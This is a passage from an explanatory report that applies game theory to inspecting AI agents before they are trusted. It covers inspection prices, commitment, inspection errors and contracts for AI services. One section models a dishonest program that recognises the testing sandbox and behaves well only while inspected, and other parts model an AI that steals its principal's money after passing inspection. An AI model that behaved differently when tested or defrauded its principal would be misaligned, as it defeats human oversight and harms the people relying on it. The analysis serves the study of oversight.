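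There are 456,976 possible passwords, so Alice has no reason to guess. Even without inspection, Bob trusts her enough to accept her proposal. She leaves his account alone and each gets 100, which is already a good outcome.

But if Alice can inspect Bob for less than 100, she will want to learn his password and steal his money. Kovařík and colleagues conclude that he will refuse to do business with her. If the price is small but positive, however, he must still accept occasionally. If he never did, she would have no reason to pay for an inspection, and he could then safely accept. If both get nothing when he refuses and an inspection costs 10, then in equilibrium Bob accepts one time in ten and Alice inspects ten times in eleven. On average, she gets 10 and he gets nothing.

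This equilibrium follows the general pattern, but the effect on Alice is the reverse of what it was in the trust game. As inspecting Bob gets cheaper, he does business with her less often and she earns less. Her inspection rate is the same at any price between 0 and 100, while Bob's probability of accepting is the price divided by 100. Her average payoff equals the price.

Alice could avoid this loss if she could convince Bob that she wouldn't inspect him, but she has no way to do so in the model. An inspection that showed whether Bob would accept and be honest, without revealing his password, would also avoid the loss. Kovařík and colleagues mention that, in practice, an agent may similarly be unwilling to reveal its behaviour if doing so would also expose private information or trade secrets.

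### Why odds-revealing inspection protects the password

If an inspection reveals only the odds, Bob can keep his password secret by sending a robot that draws it at random after Alice has looked. Stealing is then as risky for her as before. (A password that Bob picked himself and wrote into the robot's code would still be exposed.)

The previous section showed that odds-revealing inspection is usually worse at producing cooperation than action-revealing inspection. But in the follow-up paper, Kovařík and colleagues use the password problem to prove that in some games, odds-revealing inspection introduces a Pareto-improving equilibrium and action-revealing inspection does not (Theorem 5.11).

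This game extends the partial-trust game in two ways. First, either player can abandon the game, which gives both of them −200. Second, if neither does, Bob must put everything he has above −200, an amount x, into an account with one of three passwords. If Alice guesses the password, she gains x + 1 and Bob loses the same amount. If she guesses wrong, she loses 2(x + 1).

With three equally likely passwords, a blind guess would cost Alice

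(2/3) · 2(x + 1) − (1/3) · (x + 1) = x + 1

on average, so she doesn't try. Odds-revealing inspection doesn't change this calculation. The players can therefore still use the equilibrium from the partial-trust game, in which Bob is fairly honest and both make a profit.

Action-revealing inspection would show Alice the password. Whenever she inspected Bob, she could leave him with −201, slightly less than he would get by abandoning the game. At a price below 0.1, he abandons it at least 90 per cent of the time in every equilibrium. Both players then average far below the zero they would each get if Alice walked out and nobody could inspect anyone.

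The construction is artificial, but it isolates a real difference between the two kinds of inspection. The randomness that lets Bob hide some betrayals from Alice also lets him keep a harmless secret from her, so whether it does more harm or good depends on what he would use it for.

### When both prefer a price in between

Sometimes the players need inspection to be cheap enough to deter Bob and expensive enough to restrain Alice. Kovařík and colleagues show this by combining the guessing game and the joint business. Either player can walk out, which gives both nothing. If Alice trusts Bob, he chooses which of two games they play:

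- **The guessing game.** Bob picks a number from a huge range. Alice has almost no chance of guessing it without inspection, so she pays him 150. If she has inspected him, she wins 150 from him instead.
- **The joint business.** Each of them makes 100. If Alice has inspected Bob, she can steal his share and get 200. He then ends up slightly worse off than if he had walked out, which the calculations below round to zero.

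Alice and Bob both get nothing if inspection is either impossible or free. If it is impossible, Bob would choose the guessing game and take 150 from Alice, so she walks out. If it is free, Bob would lose money in either game, so he walks out.

Now suppose that an inspection costs 101. Inspecting would gain Alice 300 in the guessing game, which is more than the cost, but only 100 in the joint business, which is less. If she knew that Bob had chosen the joint business, she would not pay to inspect his password.

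She has to decide whether to inspect before she knows which game he has chosen, so the players again have to mix. If Alice inspects with probability s, the guessing game is worth 150 − 300s to Bob and the joint business is worth 100 − 100s. The two are equal when s is 1/4. If Bob chooses the guessing game with probability d, inspecting instead of trusting blindly gains Alice 100 + 200d on average. This equals the price of 101 when d is 1/200. (The paper prints 1/400, which doesn't make her indifferent.)

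In this equilibrium, Alice averages 98.75 and Bob averages 75. Both are much better off than they would be with free inspection or none. Alice still steals from Bob nearly one time in four, since she has already paid for the inspection by the time she learns that he chose the joint business. If the price rises further, Bob's payoff stays at 75 while Alice's falls, reaching zero at a price of 180.

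As in the law-enforcement game, a harsher penalty would reduce the need for inspection. If Bob had to pay 300 when Alice guessed his number, she would need to inspect him only one time in seven. This would raise his average payoff to about 86, because she would steal from him less often.

### How hard it is to tell whether inspection helps

A natural next step from these examples is a general test that determines from a table of payoffs whether inspection would help. Half of that task, finding the equilibria, is easy for most games with cheap inspection. Kovařík and colleagues consider games with payoffs drawn at random, which they call generic. If the price of inspection is positive but below the first breakpoint above zero, every equilibrium of such a game is either pure or has each player mixing exactly two actions (Theorem 1). All of these equilibria can be found in time proportional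 to the number of cells in the payoff table (Theorem 2).

The method looks for patterns like the one in Alice's game, where she mixes inspection with blind trust and Bobble mixes cooperation with betrayal:

1. Find each player's best reply to every action of the other player.
2. For each action of the principal, consider the agent's actions to which it is the best reply, and keep the one that pays the agent most. In Alice's game, this pairs trust with cooperation.
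3. For each pair, find the agent's most attractive deviation. There are at most two to consider. One, like betrayal in the trust game, pays if the principal doesn't look. The other, like playing Right when Alice plays Down in the commitment game, pays only if she does.
4. For each combination, calculate the probabilities that make both players indifferent, and check that no other action would be better for either of them.

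If each player has 1,000 actions, the payoff table has a million cells, but a search has to check at most 2,000 combinations. Without this shortcut, it would have to consider every set of actions that a player might mix, and 1,000 actions form more sets than a computer could list.

Kovařík and colleagues conclude that in generic games it is easy to determine whether inspection is likely to be beneficial. Their theorem supports this only in part. It can be used to find every equilibrium with inspection, but a full comparison also requires the equilibria without inspection, which the theorem doesn't make easier to find.

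The shortcut also fails when payoffs have a special structure. Kovařík and colleagues insert an arbitrary game into a trust game, and the players play it whenever the agent betrays a principal who has trusted it. The temptation to betray depends on how the inserted game would end, so finding the equilibria of the combined game is as hard as finding those of the inserted game, even when inspection is cheap (Theorem 3).

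In general, it is even harder to determine whether inspection helps. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions where a "yes" is quick to check given the right evidence. For example, a completed timetable with no clashes proves that such a timetable is possible. A question is NP-hard if a fast method for answering it would also give a fast method for every question in NP. The class co-NP contains the questions where a "no" is quick to check, for instance from a single counterexample, and co-NP-hard is defined the same way. Most computer scientists believe that no fast method exists for NP-hard or co-NP-hard questions.

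For action-revealing inspection, Kovařík and colleagues prove that it is co-NP-hard to determine whether inspection adds an equilibrium that is at least as good for both players as every old one (Theorem 4). The proof starts from a question already known to be NP-hard, which is whether a given game has an equilibrium that pays the principal more than some amount x. It then builds a larger game around the given one:

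1. Both players vote on whether to play the given game. The payoffs make it best for the agent to vote yes if the principal can't inspect, and she then votes yes too.
2. If she is certain to inspect, the agent does better to vote no. She responds by voting no as well. She then gets exactly x, and the agent gets more than it could in the given game.
3. To make sure that she inspects even when it is expensive, the players also play rock-paper-scissors for stakes high enough to justify the fee.

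Inspection therefore helps both players unless the given game has an equilibrium that gives the principal a payoff above x. Finding out whether such an equilibrium exists is the hard part.

For odds-revealing inspection, Kovařík and colleagues prove in the follow-up paper that it is NP-hard to decide whether inspection makes the outcome better, whether "better" refers to both players' payoffs, either player's payoff alone, the total or the smaller of the two (Theorem 4.2). Their proof also uses games in which it is hard to tell whether a good equilibrium exists without inspection. Inspection is guaranteed to produce a good outcome in these games, so it is an improvement only if no such equilibrium exists.

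Odds-revealing inspection adds a complication because the agent can choose among infinitely many robots. Kovařík and colleagues show that analyzing a finite number is always enough, just as three were enough in the partial-trust game. But their upper limit on this number doubles with each additional action available to the agent. They leave open exactly how hard it is to find an inspection equilibrium in such a game.

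These hardness results concern the worst case. If most computer scientists are right, no quick test works for every game, but many individual games are easy, and Alice's can be solved by hand.

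## How much commitment power does each side need?

Bobble needs a lot of commitment power. In the standard example, cooperation is impossible, whatever inspection costs, if Bobble has more than a one-in-five chance of changing its program after Alice inspects it. Alice needs no commitment power for the inspection equilibrium to exist. But if she could commit to inspecting five times in six, Bobble would stop betraying her, and she would earn about $3,000 more per deal.

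### If Bobble can change the program after the inspection

Kovařík and colleagues compare inspection to a payment that lets the other player commit. Alice's $7,000 buys that commitment only if the program she inspects is the one that later manages her money, as their model assumes. The extension below, worked out for this report, drops that assumption.

Suppose that once Alice has decided to trust the AI, Bobble gets a chance to replace the program with probability r, which both players know. Alice can no longer respond, so Bobble uses every such chance to steal. If she trusts a program that was honest when Bobble submitted it, she now earns

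25(1 − r) − 100r = 25 − 125r

on average, and Bobble earns 25 + 125r. Alice's amount falls to zero when r reaches 20 per cent, or G/(G + L) in letters. Above that, even a free inspection is useless to her, because she would refuse the best program she could possibly find.

At r = 10 per cent, an honest program is worth 12.5 to Alice and 37.5 to Bobble. The indifference principle gives the rest:

1. If Bobble submits a dishonest program with probability d, blind trust is worth 12.5(1 − d) − 100d to Alice and inspection is worth 12.5(1 − d) − 7. The two are equal when d is 7 per cent, as before.
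2. An honest program earns Bobble 37.5 whether Alice inspects it or not. A dishonest one earns 150 if she trusts blindly and nothing if she inspects. The two are equal when she trusts blindly one time in four, so she inspects 75 per cent of the time.

The next table shows the inspection equilibrium at a price of $7,000. At 15 per cent there isn't one, so Alice walks out.

| Chance of replacement | Alice inspects | Alice gets | Bobble gets | Games that end in theft | Price ceiling |
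|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 83% | 16.25 | 25 | 1% | 20 |
| 5% | 79% | 10.4 | 31.25 | 6% | 15.8 |
| 10% | 75% | 4.6 | 37.5 | 11% | 11.1 |
| 15% | Never | 0 | 0 | 0% | 5.9 |

Bobble would therefore like a lock that is slightly loose. If it could choose r, the chance of replacement, openly, it would pick a value just under 14 per cent, where the equilibrium disappears, and leave Alice with almost nothing. If it could choose r in secret, nothing would hold it below that level, so Alice would expect it to replace the program every time and would refuse to deal. A small chance of replacement does less damage than odds-revealing inspection, although both hide a random draw from Alice, because the technology fixes the odds of replacement. Bobble could set the odds of its robot itself and always had a reason to push them to the limit.

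Other models of secret revision also leave some room for cooperation. In *Price leadership, spying, and secret price changes*, Fan, Jun and Wolfstetter (2023) study a firm whose rival has a spy. The spy reports the firm's price before the rival sets its own, but the firm may then get a chance to change its price secretly. The report is therefore unreliable, though still informative, because each firm has private information and the rival can't work out the price in advance. The model has equilibria that support collusion between the two firms at their customers' expense.

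### If Bobble can rule out only some kinds of betrayal

A firm may also be able to promise part of what Alice wants. *The Limits of Commitment* (Bizzotto, Hinnosaar and Vigier, 2022) distinguishes models in which a leader picks an action and may revise it later from models in which the leader can only rule out certain actions. In the paper's own model, which is of the second kind, the leader publicly picks one set of actions from a given collection. Both players then choose simultaneously, and the leader must choose from that set. For example, a fishing company's competitors can count the boats it sends out, so they know the most it can catch but not how much it will.

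If the sets of actions the leader can commit to are intervals that don't overlap, the leader always earns at least as much as with no commitment and at most as much as with full commitment. Other collections of sets can leave the leader worse off than having no commitment power. In one example, two firms choose how much to produce, and each would produce 5/11 without commitment. The leader can either limit itself to between 1/8 and 1/3 or keep every option outside that range. If it keeps the other options, the rival may expect it to produce only 1/8 and so produce a large amount itself. The leader then does better to accept the limit and produce 1/3, which earns it about a third less than it would get without commitment.

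Partial commitment can backfire in Alice's game too, but there it hurts Alice. Suppose her bank limits withdrawals, so that a dishonest AI could take the $50,000 profit and only $10,000 of her savings. Betrayal would now cost her 10 and earn Bobble 60. Bobble still prefers this to the 25 it gets for honesty, so Alice still can't trust it blindly every time. Because she has so little to lose, a $7,000 inspection is worth buying only if Bobble is dishonest at least 70 per cent of the time. In the inspection equilibrium, Alice's average payoff falls from 16.25 to 0.5, and Bobble still gets 25. The limit would help her if it were strict enough that theft earned Bobble less than honesty, and then she wouldn't need to inspect at all.

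### If chance decides whether Alice sees the program

A related uncertainty arises in security games, where a defender assigns guards to targets at random and an attacker may or may not have watched long enough to learn the odds. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014) proposes a model in which the defender commits to odds and the attacker sees them with a fixed probability. *Solving Stackelberg Games with Uncertain Observability* (Korzhyk, Conitzer and Parr, 2011) presents the first algorithm for solving such games.

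In the paper's example, the leader chooses Up or Down and gets 0.5 without commitment. If the follower is certain to see her odds, she can get about 9.1 by playing Up eight times in nine. The game is symmetrical, so playing Down eight times in nine is just as good. When the follower sees her odds only 99 per cent of the time, he can't count on her favouring Up. If he did, she could switch to favouring Down, losing nothing when he saw the change and gaining when he didn't. In equilibrium, she therefore chooses between the two sets of odds with equal probability. By the payoffs in the example, she still earns about 9.0, only slightly less than when he is certain to see her odds.

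The same assumption would change the outcome of Alice's game. Suppose there is a fixed probability that she sees, automatically and for free, what Bobble's program will do. If that probability is at least 5/6, Bobble earns at most 150/6 = 25 from dishonesty, so it has no reason to cheat. Alice can then trust it even when she has seen nothing, and both get the full 25.

Alice and Bobble cooperate some of the time even if Alice has only a one-half chance of seeing Bobble's program. Bobble is honest 80 per cent of the time, and when Alice sees nothing she trusts it one time in five. Alice's average payoff is 10 and Bobble's is 15. The walk-out equilibria also disappear, because an honest program earns Bobble something whenever Alice sees it.

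Alice could get some of this benefit in the original game by giving up her freedom to skip inspections.

### If Alice can bind herself to an inspection rate

Suppose that Alice announces that she will inspect five times in six and otherwise trust blindly, and that Bobble knows she can't go back on it. At that rate, Bobble earns the same from honesty and dishonesty. If it chooses honesty, Alice collects her 25 every time and pays the fee five times in six. She averages

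25 − (5/6) · 7 = 19.17

compared with 16.25 in the inspection equilibrium. The difference of 2.92 is the profit that refused deals used to cost. Bobble gets 25 either way.

Commitment also makes more expensive inspections worthwhile. Alice never pays more than $20,000 without it, but with it she profits at any price up to $30,000, because she pays only five times in six and Bobble never betrays her. Her announcement also eliminates the walk-out equilibria, since Bobble knows that an honest program will win her trust.

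The rate of 5/6 is the same as in the inspection equilibrium, and only Bobble's behaviour changes. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* reports a similar result for a large class of security games with a single attack. In these games, the defender's best commitment is also an equilibrium strategy without commitment, so she can play it without knowing whether the attacker has watched her. This is often not true if the attacker can strike several targets at once.

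Maschler introduced this idea, now called inspector leadership, in 1966. Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir (2002) argue in *Inspection games* that leadership suits inspectors because they can announce a plan and credibly stick to it, while someone who intends to break the law can't announce that. A textbook chapter, *Inspector Leadership*, adds that people under inspection obey the rules in the vast majority of cases. This fits better with an inspector who leads than with an equilibrium in which only violations give the inspector a reason to work.

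But if the announcement works, Alice is tempted to break her word, since quietly giving up inspections would save her 5.83 per deal on average. If Bobble realised that she could do this, it would ignore the announcement, and the two would be playing the game without commitment again.

Bobble might instead judge Alice by her record, which makes committing to a rate of exactly 5/6 risky. *Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation* (2019) shows that the ideal commitment can perform badly when the follower has only a limited number of observations, because the leader's payoff may be much lower at a slightly different commitment. Suppose Bobble looks at Alice's last 12 deals and betrays her if she inspected fewer than ten of them. Even if her true rate is 5/6, she will fall short by chance about 32 per cent of the time. Her average payoff would then be only 5.7, much less than she gets without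 any commitment.

Inspecting every time would be safer, because it gives her 18 whatever sample Bobble draws, and it costs only 1.17 more per deal than the ideal rate. It is also easier to verify, since a single missed inspection proves that she has broken her word, which it would not do if she had promised to inspect five times in six.

Bobble may also see only part of what Alice does. *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment* (2016) analyses security games in which some of the defender's actions look identical to the attacker, so she can commit only to choices the attacker can tell apart. For example, Bobble might see that Alice has hired a programmer but not whether he ran the code. Alice could then commit to hiring him, but not to having him run the code.

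An inspector can sometimes do better by waiting than by committing first. In *Commitment versus Flexibility in Enforcement Games*, Leshem and Tabbach (2012) consider violations that an authority can see before it decides how hard to investigate, such as an oil spill. If the authority commits in advance to one level of investigation for every spill, it deters polluters but spends too much on small cases. If it waits, polluters keep their spills small to avoid a thorough investigation. Waiting is better when penalties are low, because the threat of investigation then does little to deter polluters.

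Alice can't use this strategy, because the first visible sign of a violation would be an empty account. In the model, committing can't hurt her, since she can always commit to what she would have done anyway.

Her commitment is a poor substitute for Bobble's, however. The table shows average payoffs at a price of $7,000, with Alice's first.

| | Alice decides each time | Alice is bound to an inspection rate |
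|---|---|---|
| Bobble can't replace the program | 16.25, 25 | 19.17, 25 |
| Bobble has a 10% chance to replace it | 4.6, 37.5 | 7.25, 37.5 |

A 10 per cent chance of replacement lowers Alice's payoff by about four times as much as committing herself raises it. At this price, her commitment raises the highest chance of replacement she can tolerate only from 14 to 16 per cent, and nothing she does can raise it above 20 per cent.

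### Inspection rates in contracts for AI services

Alice can only accept or refuse Bobble's terms. A principal who can also set payments has more to gain from committing to an inspection rate. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz and colleagues, 2026) examines this possibility. The principal pays a provider to produce text or code with a language model, and the provider may secretly use a cheaper model than she expects. She first gets a rough sign of quality, such as the length of an answer. She can then pay for a closer look, such as a human rating, and the contract can make the provider's payment depend on the result.

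In one of their examples, good work costs the provider 1 and is worth 2 to the principal. Bad work costs nothing and is worth nothing. The rough indication is uninformative, but an inspection costing 1 reveals whether the work was good. If the principal always inspects, she pays 1 for the work and 1 for the inspection, which leaves her with nothing.

If she commits to inspecting one time in ten and paying 10 when an inspection finds good work, the provider still expects to earn 1, which covers its cost. Inspections now cost her only 0.1 on average, so she keeps 0.9. If she inspects one time in a hundred and pays 100, she keeps 0.99. She can always do better by inspecting less and paying more, so there is no best contract. Saig and colleagues prove that this happens whenever inspection would otherwise be a real expense. They also consider the result unrealistic, because it requires enormous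 payments that the provider almost never receives.

Either of two changes restores a best contract: requiring that an inspection never increase the payment, or letting the principal commit to payments but not to an inspection rate. Without a committed rate, she will inspect some of the time only if she is indifferent between inspecting and not inspecting. For Alice, this requires Bobble to be dishonest now and then. The client of an AI provider can be indifferent even if the provider always does good work, because the contract can let her pay less after an inspection, by enough to cover the cost of inspecting.

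This gives her a reason to inspect, but it can use up everything she would have saved. In the example with good and bad work, an uncommitted principal again ends up with nothing. Saig and colleagues prove that whenever the best contract under either restriction involves paid inspection, a principal with full commitment could get the same work for less. Random inspection is still better than a fixed rule without commitment, but only in some cases.

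Rare inspections with large bonuses suit an agent who might do poor work, but they wouldn't help Alice, whose agent can run off with the money. In the example, a provider that cheats saves only 1, so an expected bonus of 1 is enough however rarely the principal inspects. Bobble gains 125 by cheating Alice if she trusts it blindly. If she inspected only half the time, she would have to pay it an expected bonus of 50 to keep it honest, which is twice her own profit. Inspecting five times in six costs her 5.83.

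### If nobody can tell how committed the other side is

So far, both players have known how firmly Bobble is bound. Li (2026) asks in *Hidden Commitment Power is Powerless* what happens when only the party making the promise knows. (Li calls that party the principal. In Alice's game, the role belongs to Bobble.)

In the main example, a borrower offers an investor an interest rate. The investor decides how much to lend, and the borrower later repays the loan with interest or defaults. If she defaults, a court seizes her assets and gives them to the investor. The more she owns, the less tempting default is, so her assets measure her commitment power.

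A borrower whom the investor knows to have assets worth 0.1 can credibly offer an interest rate of at most about 9 per cent. She attracts a small loan and earns 0.083. A borrower known to have assets of at least 0.75 can offer 50 per cent, attract a much larger loan and earn 0.25.

Suppose now that the investor can't tell them apart but knows that 80 per cent of borrowers are rich. In one equilibrium, both kinds offer 50 per cent and he lends 0.2. The rich borrower repays and earns 0.1, while the poor one defaults and earns 0.3. Li shows why this arrangement is unstable:

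1. The rich borrower considers offering slightly less than 20 per cent. An investor who was sure of repayment would lend slightly less than 0.2, and she would earn about 0.16.
2. The poor borrower would lose by making the same offer, whatever the investor believed. She never pays the interest, so a lower rate saves her nothing, and she would get a slightly smaller loan.
3. The investor should therefore conclude that the offer comes from a rich borrower. This step uses the Intuitive Criterion, a standard rule in game theory that nobody should attribute a surprising move to a player who could only lose by it.
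4. The rich borrower then gains by making the offer, so the original arrangement wasn't stable.

The rich borrower can't set herself apart permanently either. If an offer identified her and attracted a larger loan than the poor borrower gets, the poor borrower would copy it and default. In every equilibrium that satisfies the criterion, both types offer about 9 per cent and earn 0.083. Li proves more generally that, for a broad class of contracts, every type earns what the least committed type would earn if the other side knew its type. A credit rating therefore helps only if it rules out the worst borrowers, and each borrower gets the terms that the weakest member of her rating band would get.

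The theorem doesn't apply directly to Alice's game. Suppose that 90 per cent of firms can't replace a program after inspection, 10 per cent always can, and Alice can't tell them apart. The firms that can replace their programs always submit honest ones and then steal. By the indifference principle, there is an equilibrium in which Alice inspects five times in six and averages 3.75, while a firm that can't replace its program gets 25 and one that can gets 150. Alice would walk out on all of them if the least committed firm determined the outcome, as in Li's model, but here her decision depends on the average across firms.

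The difference arises because Alice can only trust a firm with everything or nothing. The rich borrower reveals herself by accepting a slightly smaller loan, which a defaulter wouldn't do, but an honest firm can't ask Alice to trust it with slightly less. Promising her a larger share of the profit doesn't prove honesty either, because a thief could make the same promise and never pay. A firm in Alice's game therefore gains nothing by binding itself unless she can see that it has done so.

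### What could bind them

A cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file, would give Alice some of the evidence she needs. In practice, any change to the file changes the hash. If her programmer records the hash of the program he inspects, Alice can later show that a program with a different hash isn't the one he inspected. But if the AI runs on Bobble's computers, Bobble could report the old hash while running new code.

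Attested execution addresses this problem by having a processor with a built-in secret key sign a statement of which program it has loaded. Alice then has to trust the maker of the chip instead of Bobble. Saig and colleagues mention hardware-assisted verification as one proposed remedy for providers that secretly substitute cheaper models, which is hard to detect from a model's answers alone. Neither a hash nor a signed statement covers what the program reads while it runs, so an unchanged program that takes instructions from Bobble over the internet could still turn dishonest after the inspection.

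A contract could make replacement unprofitable instead of impossible. Replacing the program gains Bobble $125,000, so if Alice could prove it in court half the time, the penalty would have to exceed $250,000. Bobble planned to disguise the theft as a malfunction, which makes theft itself hard to prove. A mismatch between two hashes is much easier to prove. (If the courts could reliably punish the theft, Alice wouldn't need to inspect at all.)

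Alice needs different tools to commit herself, because she is tempted to save the fee. Leshem and Tabbach suggest that an enforcement authority can commit itself through contracts with its employees. Alice could pay a programmer a fixed salary for enough hours to inspect five programs in six. Once she has paid him, skipping an inspection saves her nothing. Bobble would have to know about the contract, but not which programs the programmer will choose.

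Alice could also leave the choice to an independent inspector who checks a fixed share of programs for many clients and publishes the totals. Bobble could then see the inspection rate, and Alice would no longer decide whether to inspect. But because nearly all the programs are honest, the inspector would be tempted to collect the fee and skip the work, so somebody would occasionally have to check that he does the inspections.

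## What if inspection makes mistakes, or the agent can tell it is being inspected?

Cooperation is still possible when inspection makes mistakes, provided they are rare enough. In the standard example, inspection must catch more than five in six dishonest programs. If it catches fewer, Bobble prefers to betray Alice even when she always inspects, so she walks out, however little inspection costs. The same limit applies if inspection is flawless but the program can sometimes recognise it and behave well until it is over.

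### Inspections that miss dishonest programs

The following results are worked out here from the standard example and don't come from a published model. Suppose an inspection always passes an honest program but also passes a dishonest one with probability m. Alice trusts every program that passes.

An honest program still earns Bobble 25. If Alice inspects with probability s, a dishonest one earns 150 whenever she trusts blindly and whenever the inspection misses it, for an average of

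150(1 − s) + 150sm

The two are equal when s is (5/6)/(1 − m). At a miss rate of 10 per cent, Alice must therefore inspect 92.6 per cent of the time instead of 83.3 per cent. At a miss rate of one in six (R/H), she must inspect every time. Above that, she can't deter Bobble at all. At 20 per cent, for instance, betrayal would earn Bobble 30 even if she inspected every time.

Alice also gets less for her fee, because an inspection saves her 100 only if it catches the dishonest program. The inspection is worth exactly its $7,000 fee when 100d(1 − m) = 7, where d is again the probability that Bobble is dishonest and m is the miss rate. If m is 10 per cent, d is 7.8 per cent, and Alice averages 15.3 instead of 16.25.

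The principal would have little warning from her results that the miss rate was nearing the limit of one in six. Her average payoff falls only to 14.5 as the rate approaches that limit, then drops to zero just past it.

The limit also depends on how much Bobble can steal. With perfect inspection, doubling the prize to $300,000 only made Alice inspect more often. With imperfect inspection, it also halves the miss rate she can tolerate, to one in twelve. (If Bobble can change the code after the inspection, the limit depends on Alice's payoffs instead.)

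Alice could inspect twice. If each inspection misses 20 per cent of dishonest programs and the mistakes are independent, two inspections miss only 4 per cent. But Alice will usually trust a program that has passed once and save the second fee. She is willing to pay again only if Bobble is dishonest about 32 per cent of the time. At that rate there is an equilibrium in which she always inspects once, inspects again after about one pass in five, and averages 3.4. A second inspection doesn't help her if it misses the same dishonest programs as the first.

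### False alarms

An inspection can also condemn an honest program. Suppose that it catches every dishonest program but raises a false alarm for 10 per cent of honest ones. Inspection is then as good for Alice as blind trust when

100d = 7 + 2.5(1 − d)

The last term is the profit Alice loses by refusing honest programs. Bobble must now be dishonest 9.3 per cent of the time to keep her willing to inspect. Even if inspection were free, Bobble would have to be dishonest 2.4 per cent of the time, because Alice would still lose some good deals by acting on the results.

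| | Alice inspects | Bobble betrays | Alice gets | Bobble gets | Price ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mistakes | 83.3% | 7% | 16.25 | 25 | 20 |
| 10% misses | 92.6% | 7.8% | 15.3 | 25 | 18 |
| 10% false alarms | 84.7% | 9.3% | 13.4 | 22.9 | 18 |
| 10% of each | 94.3% | 10.3% | 12.2 | 22.6 | 16 |

A miss hurts only Alice, but a false alarm also makes Bobble lose an honest deal. Bobble therefore has a reason to help Alice avoid false alarms, for example by documenting its code, but no reason to help her catch more dishonest programs as long as the miss rate is below the limit.

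### Programs that recognise the sandbox

*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) cites the Volkswagen scandal, in which software in diesel cars detected emissions tests and temporarily switched to a cleaner mode. Suppose Bobble's dishonest program similarly checks for signs of the sandbox and finds them in a proportion m of inspections. It cooperates if it finds them and steals the money otherwise.

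If Alice trusts this program blindly, Bobble gets 150. If she inspects it, Bobble gets 150 with probability m and otherwise nothing. These payoffs are the same as for a program that the inspection misses with probability m, so deterrence again requires that the program recognise fewer than one inspection in six.

The calculation assumes that the program never mistakes a real deal for a test. If it mistook 20 per cent of real deals for tests, it would cooperate in them, and Alice's trust would be worth only 125 to Bobble on average. The limit would then rise from one in six to one in five.

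Inspecting again may not help. If the program recognised the sandbox by a fixed feature, such as an account with no transaction history, it would recognise it just as easily the second time. Alice would need a sandbox without that feature.

### Paying for a better report

So far, Alice has had to accept whatever accuracy the programmer offers. In *Games with espionage* (Solan and Yariv, 2004), a player chooses how much to spend on spying, and spending more buys a more reliable report on the other player's plans. Solan and Yariv find that in games with two actions per player, except in special cases, the cost of information affects whether the player buys any but not how much she buys.

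Alice's game suggests why. In an example worked out for this report, an inspection that catches every dishonest program costs P thousand dollars, and one that catches only a share a of them costs P · a². Bobble will mix honesty and betrayal only if the inspection catches exactly five dishonest programs in six. Bobble would always betray Alice if it caught fewer, and would always be honest if it caught more, in which case Alice would stop paying for inspections. She therefore buys an accuracy of 5/6 as long as P is below 18, so that dealing with Bobble is worthwhile. If P is 7, Bobble betrays her 11.7 per cent of the time. Doubling P to 14 doubles that rate but doesn't change the accuracy she buys.

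Solan and Yariv also find that the spy acts on her report as if it were certainly right. Alice does the same when she trusts every program that passes. This is reasonable, because at a miss rate of 10 per cent only about one in 120 of the programs that pass is dishonest.

Their other example is the chain-store game, in which an entrant considers challenging an established shop. The shop would like to commit to a price war, but once the entrant has arrived it would rather share the market. Solan and Yariv find that spying occurs only if the ability to commit would change the outcome. In an earlier version, also titled *Games with Espionage* (Solan and Yariv, 1998), cheap spying leads some shops to fight and others to share the market. If all the shops did the same, nobody would pay to spy on them, which is much the same reason that Bobble is only sometimes honest.

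### Paying for a better chance of an answer

A spy sent to steal a competitor's files may come back with nothing, but any files the spy does steal are probably genuine. *Simultaneous games with purchase of randomly supplied perfect information* (Young and Belmonte, 2020) models this as an oracle that gives either a true answer or no answer. The player pays for a higher chance of an answer, and she knows when she hasn't received one.

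In one of their examples, two players each choose between a small coin and a large one. If they choose the same coin, player A wins 1 from player B for the small coin or 2 for the large one. If they choose differently, nobody pays. Without an oracle, both choose the small coin two times in three. As information gets cheaper, the game goes through three phases:

1. At first, the oracle is too expensive, and A buys nothing.
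2. A then buys a steadily higher chance of an answer. B's choices don't change, because A compensates by adjusting what she does when the oracle is silent.
3. Once A has a one-half chance of an answer, she stops buying more. Instead, B avoids the large coin more and more often, which limits his losses.

More complicated games can alternate several times between one player buying more information and the other becoming more cautious.

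Alice's game follows the same pattern if she buys from an oracle at the prices listed above. If P is 20, she pays 5 for a one-half chance of an answer. Bobble is dishonest 20 per cent of the time, and when the oracle is silent, Alice trusts Bobble one time in five. As P falls to 12, she raises the chance of an answer to 5/6. Below 12, she keeps the chance at 5/6, and further price cuts make Bobble more honest.

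When inspection could make mistakes, Alice bought either an accuracy of 5/6 or no inspection. She can use a less effective oracle because she knows to be careful when it gives no answer. But a mistaken pass looks exactly like a correct one, so she can't tell when she needs to be careful.

Young and Belmonte prove that an oracle leaves every pure equilibrium in place. They infer that it has no effect on games whose only equilibria are pure, but this doesn't follow, because information can also add equilibria. For example, the commitment game in which Bob chooses Left or Right has one equilibrium without inspection, a pure one, and inspection at a price of 0.2 adds two more.

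An oracle that often gives no answer can also be better for both players than one that always answers. In another of Young and Belmonte's examples, A gets 4 and B loses 1 if A matches B's choice. If she doesn't, A gets nothing and B gains 2. B can also refuse to play, which gives both of them zero. If A knows nothing about B's choice, she averages 2 and B averages 0.5. If she always knows it, B refuses to play. But if she learns it less than a third of the time, B still plays, and A averages more than 2.

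### When both players are partly transparent

In *Game Theory with Translucent Players* (Halpern and Pass, 2013), nobody pays for information, but plans may leak. Two firms each decide whether to sue the other. Suing gains a firm r and costs its rival a larger amount, p, so both firms would normally sue. But each firm must first discuss its plans with its board, and it believes that with probability ε a plan to sue would reach the rival, who would then sue as well. Suing is now worth r − εp, which is negative if ε or p is large enough. If r is 1 and p is 20, a 10 per cent chance of a leak is enough to deter both firms from suing.

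Halpern and Pass represent the leak through what each player believes the other would do if she changed her plan, rather than as a move in the game. This avoids an endless sequence of leaks, reactions and leaks of the reactions. These beliefs need not be correct, so the model can explain why players cooperate without showing that they are right to.

*Translucent Players* (Capraro and Halpern, 2016) applies the idea to a prisoner's dilemma in which a player can pay a cost c to give the other a benefit b. A player who intends to cooperate believes that the other will cooperate with probability β, but that if she switches to defecting, the other will notice with probability α and defect in response. Cooperating is worth βb − c to her, and defecting is worth (1 − α)βb, so she cooperates if αβb is greater than c. In anonymous experiments, nobody can notice such a switch. Capraro and Halpern suggest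 that people bring the expectation of being noticed with them from everyday life, and cite evidence that liars overestimate how easily others can detect their lies.

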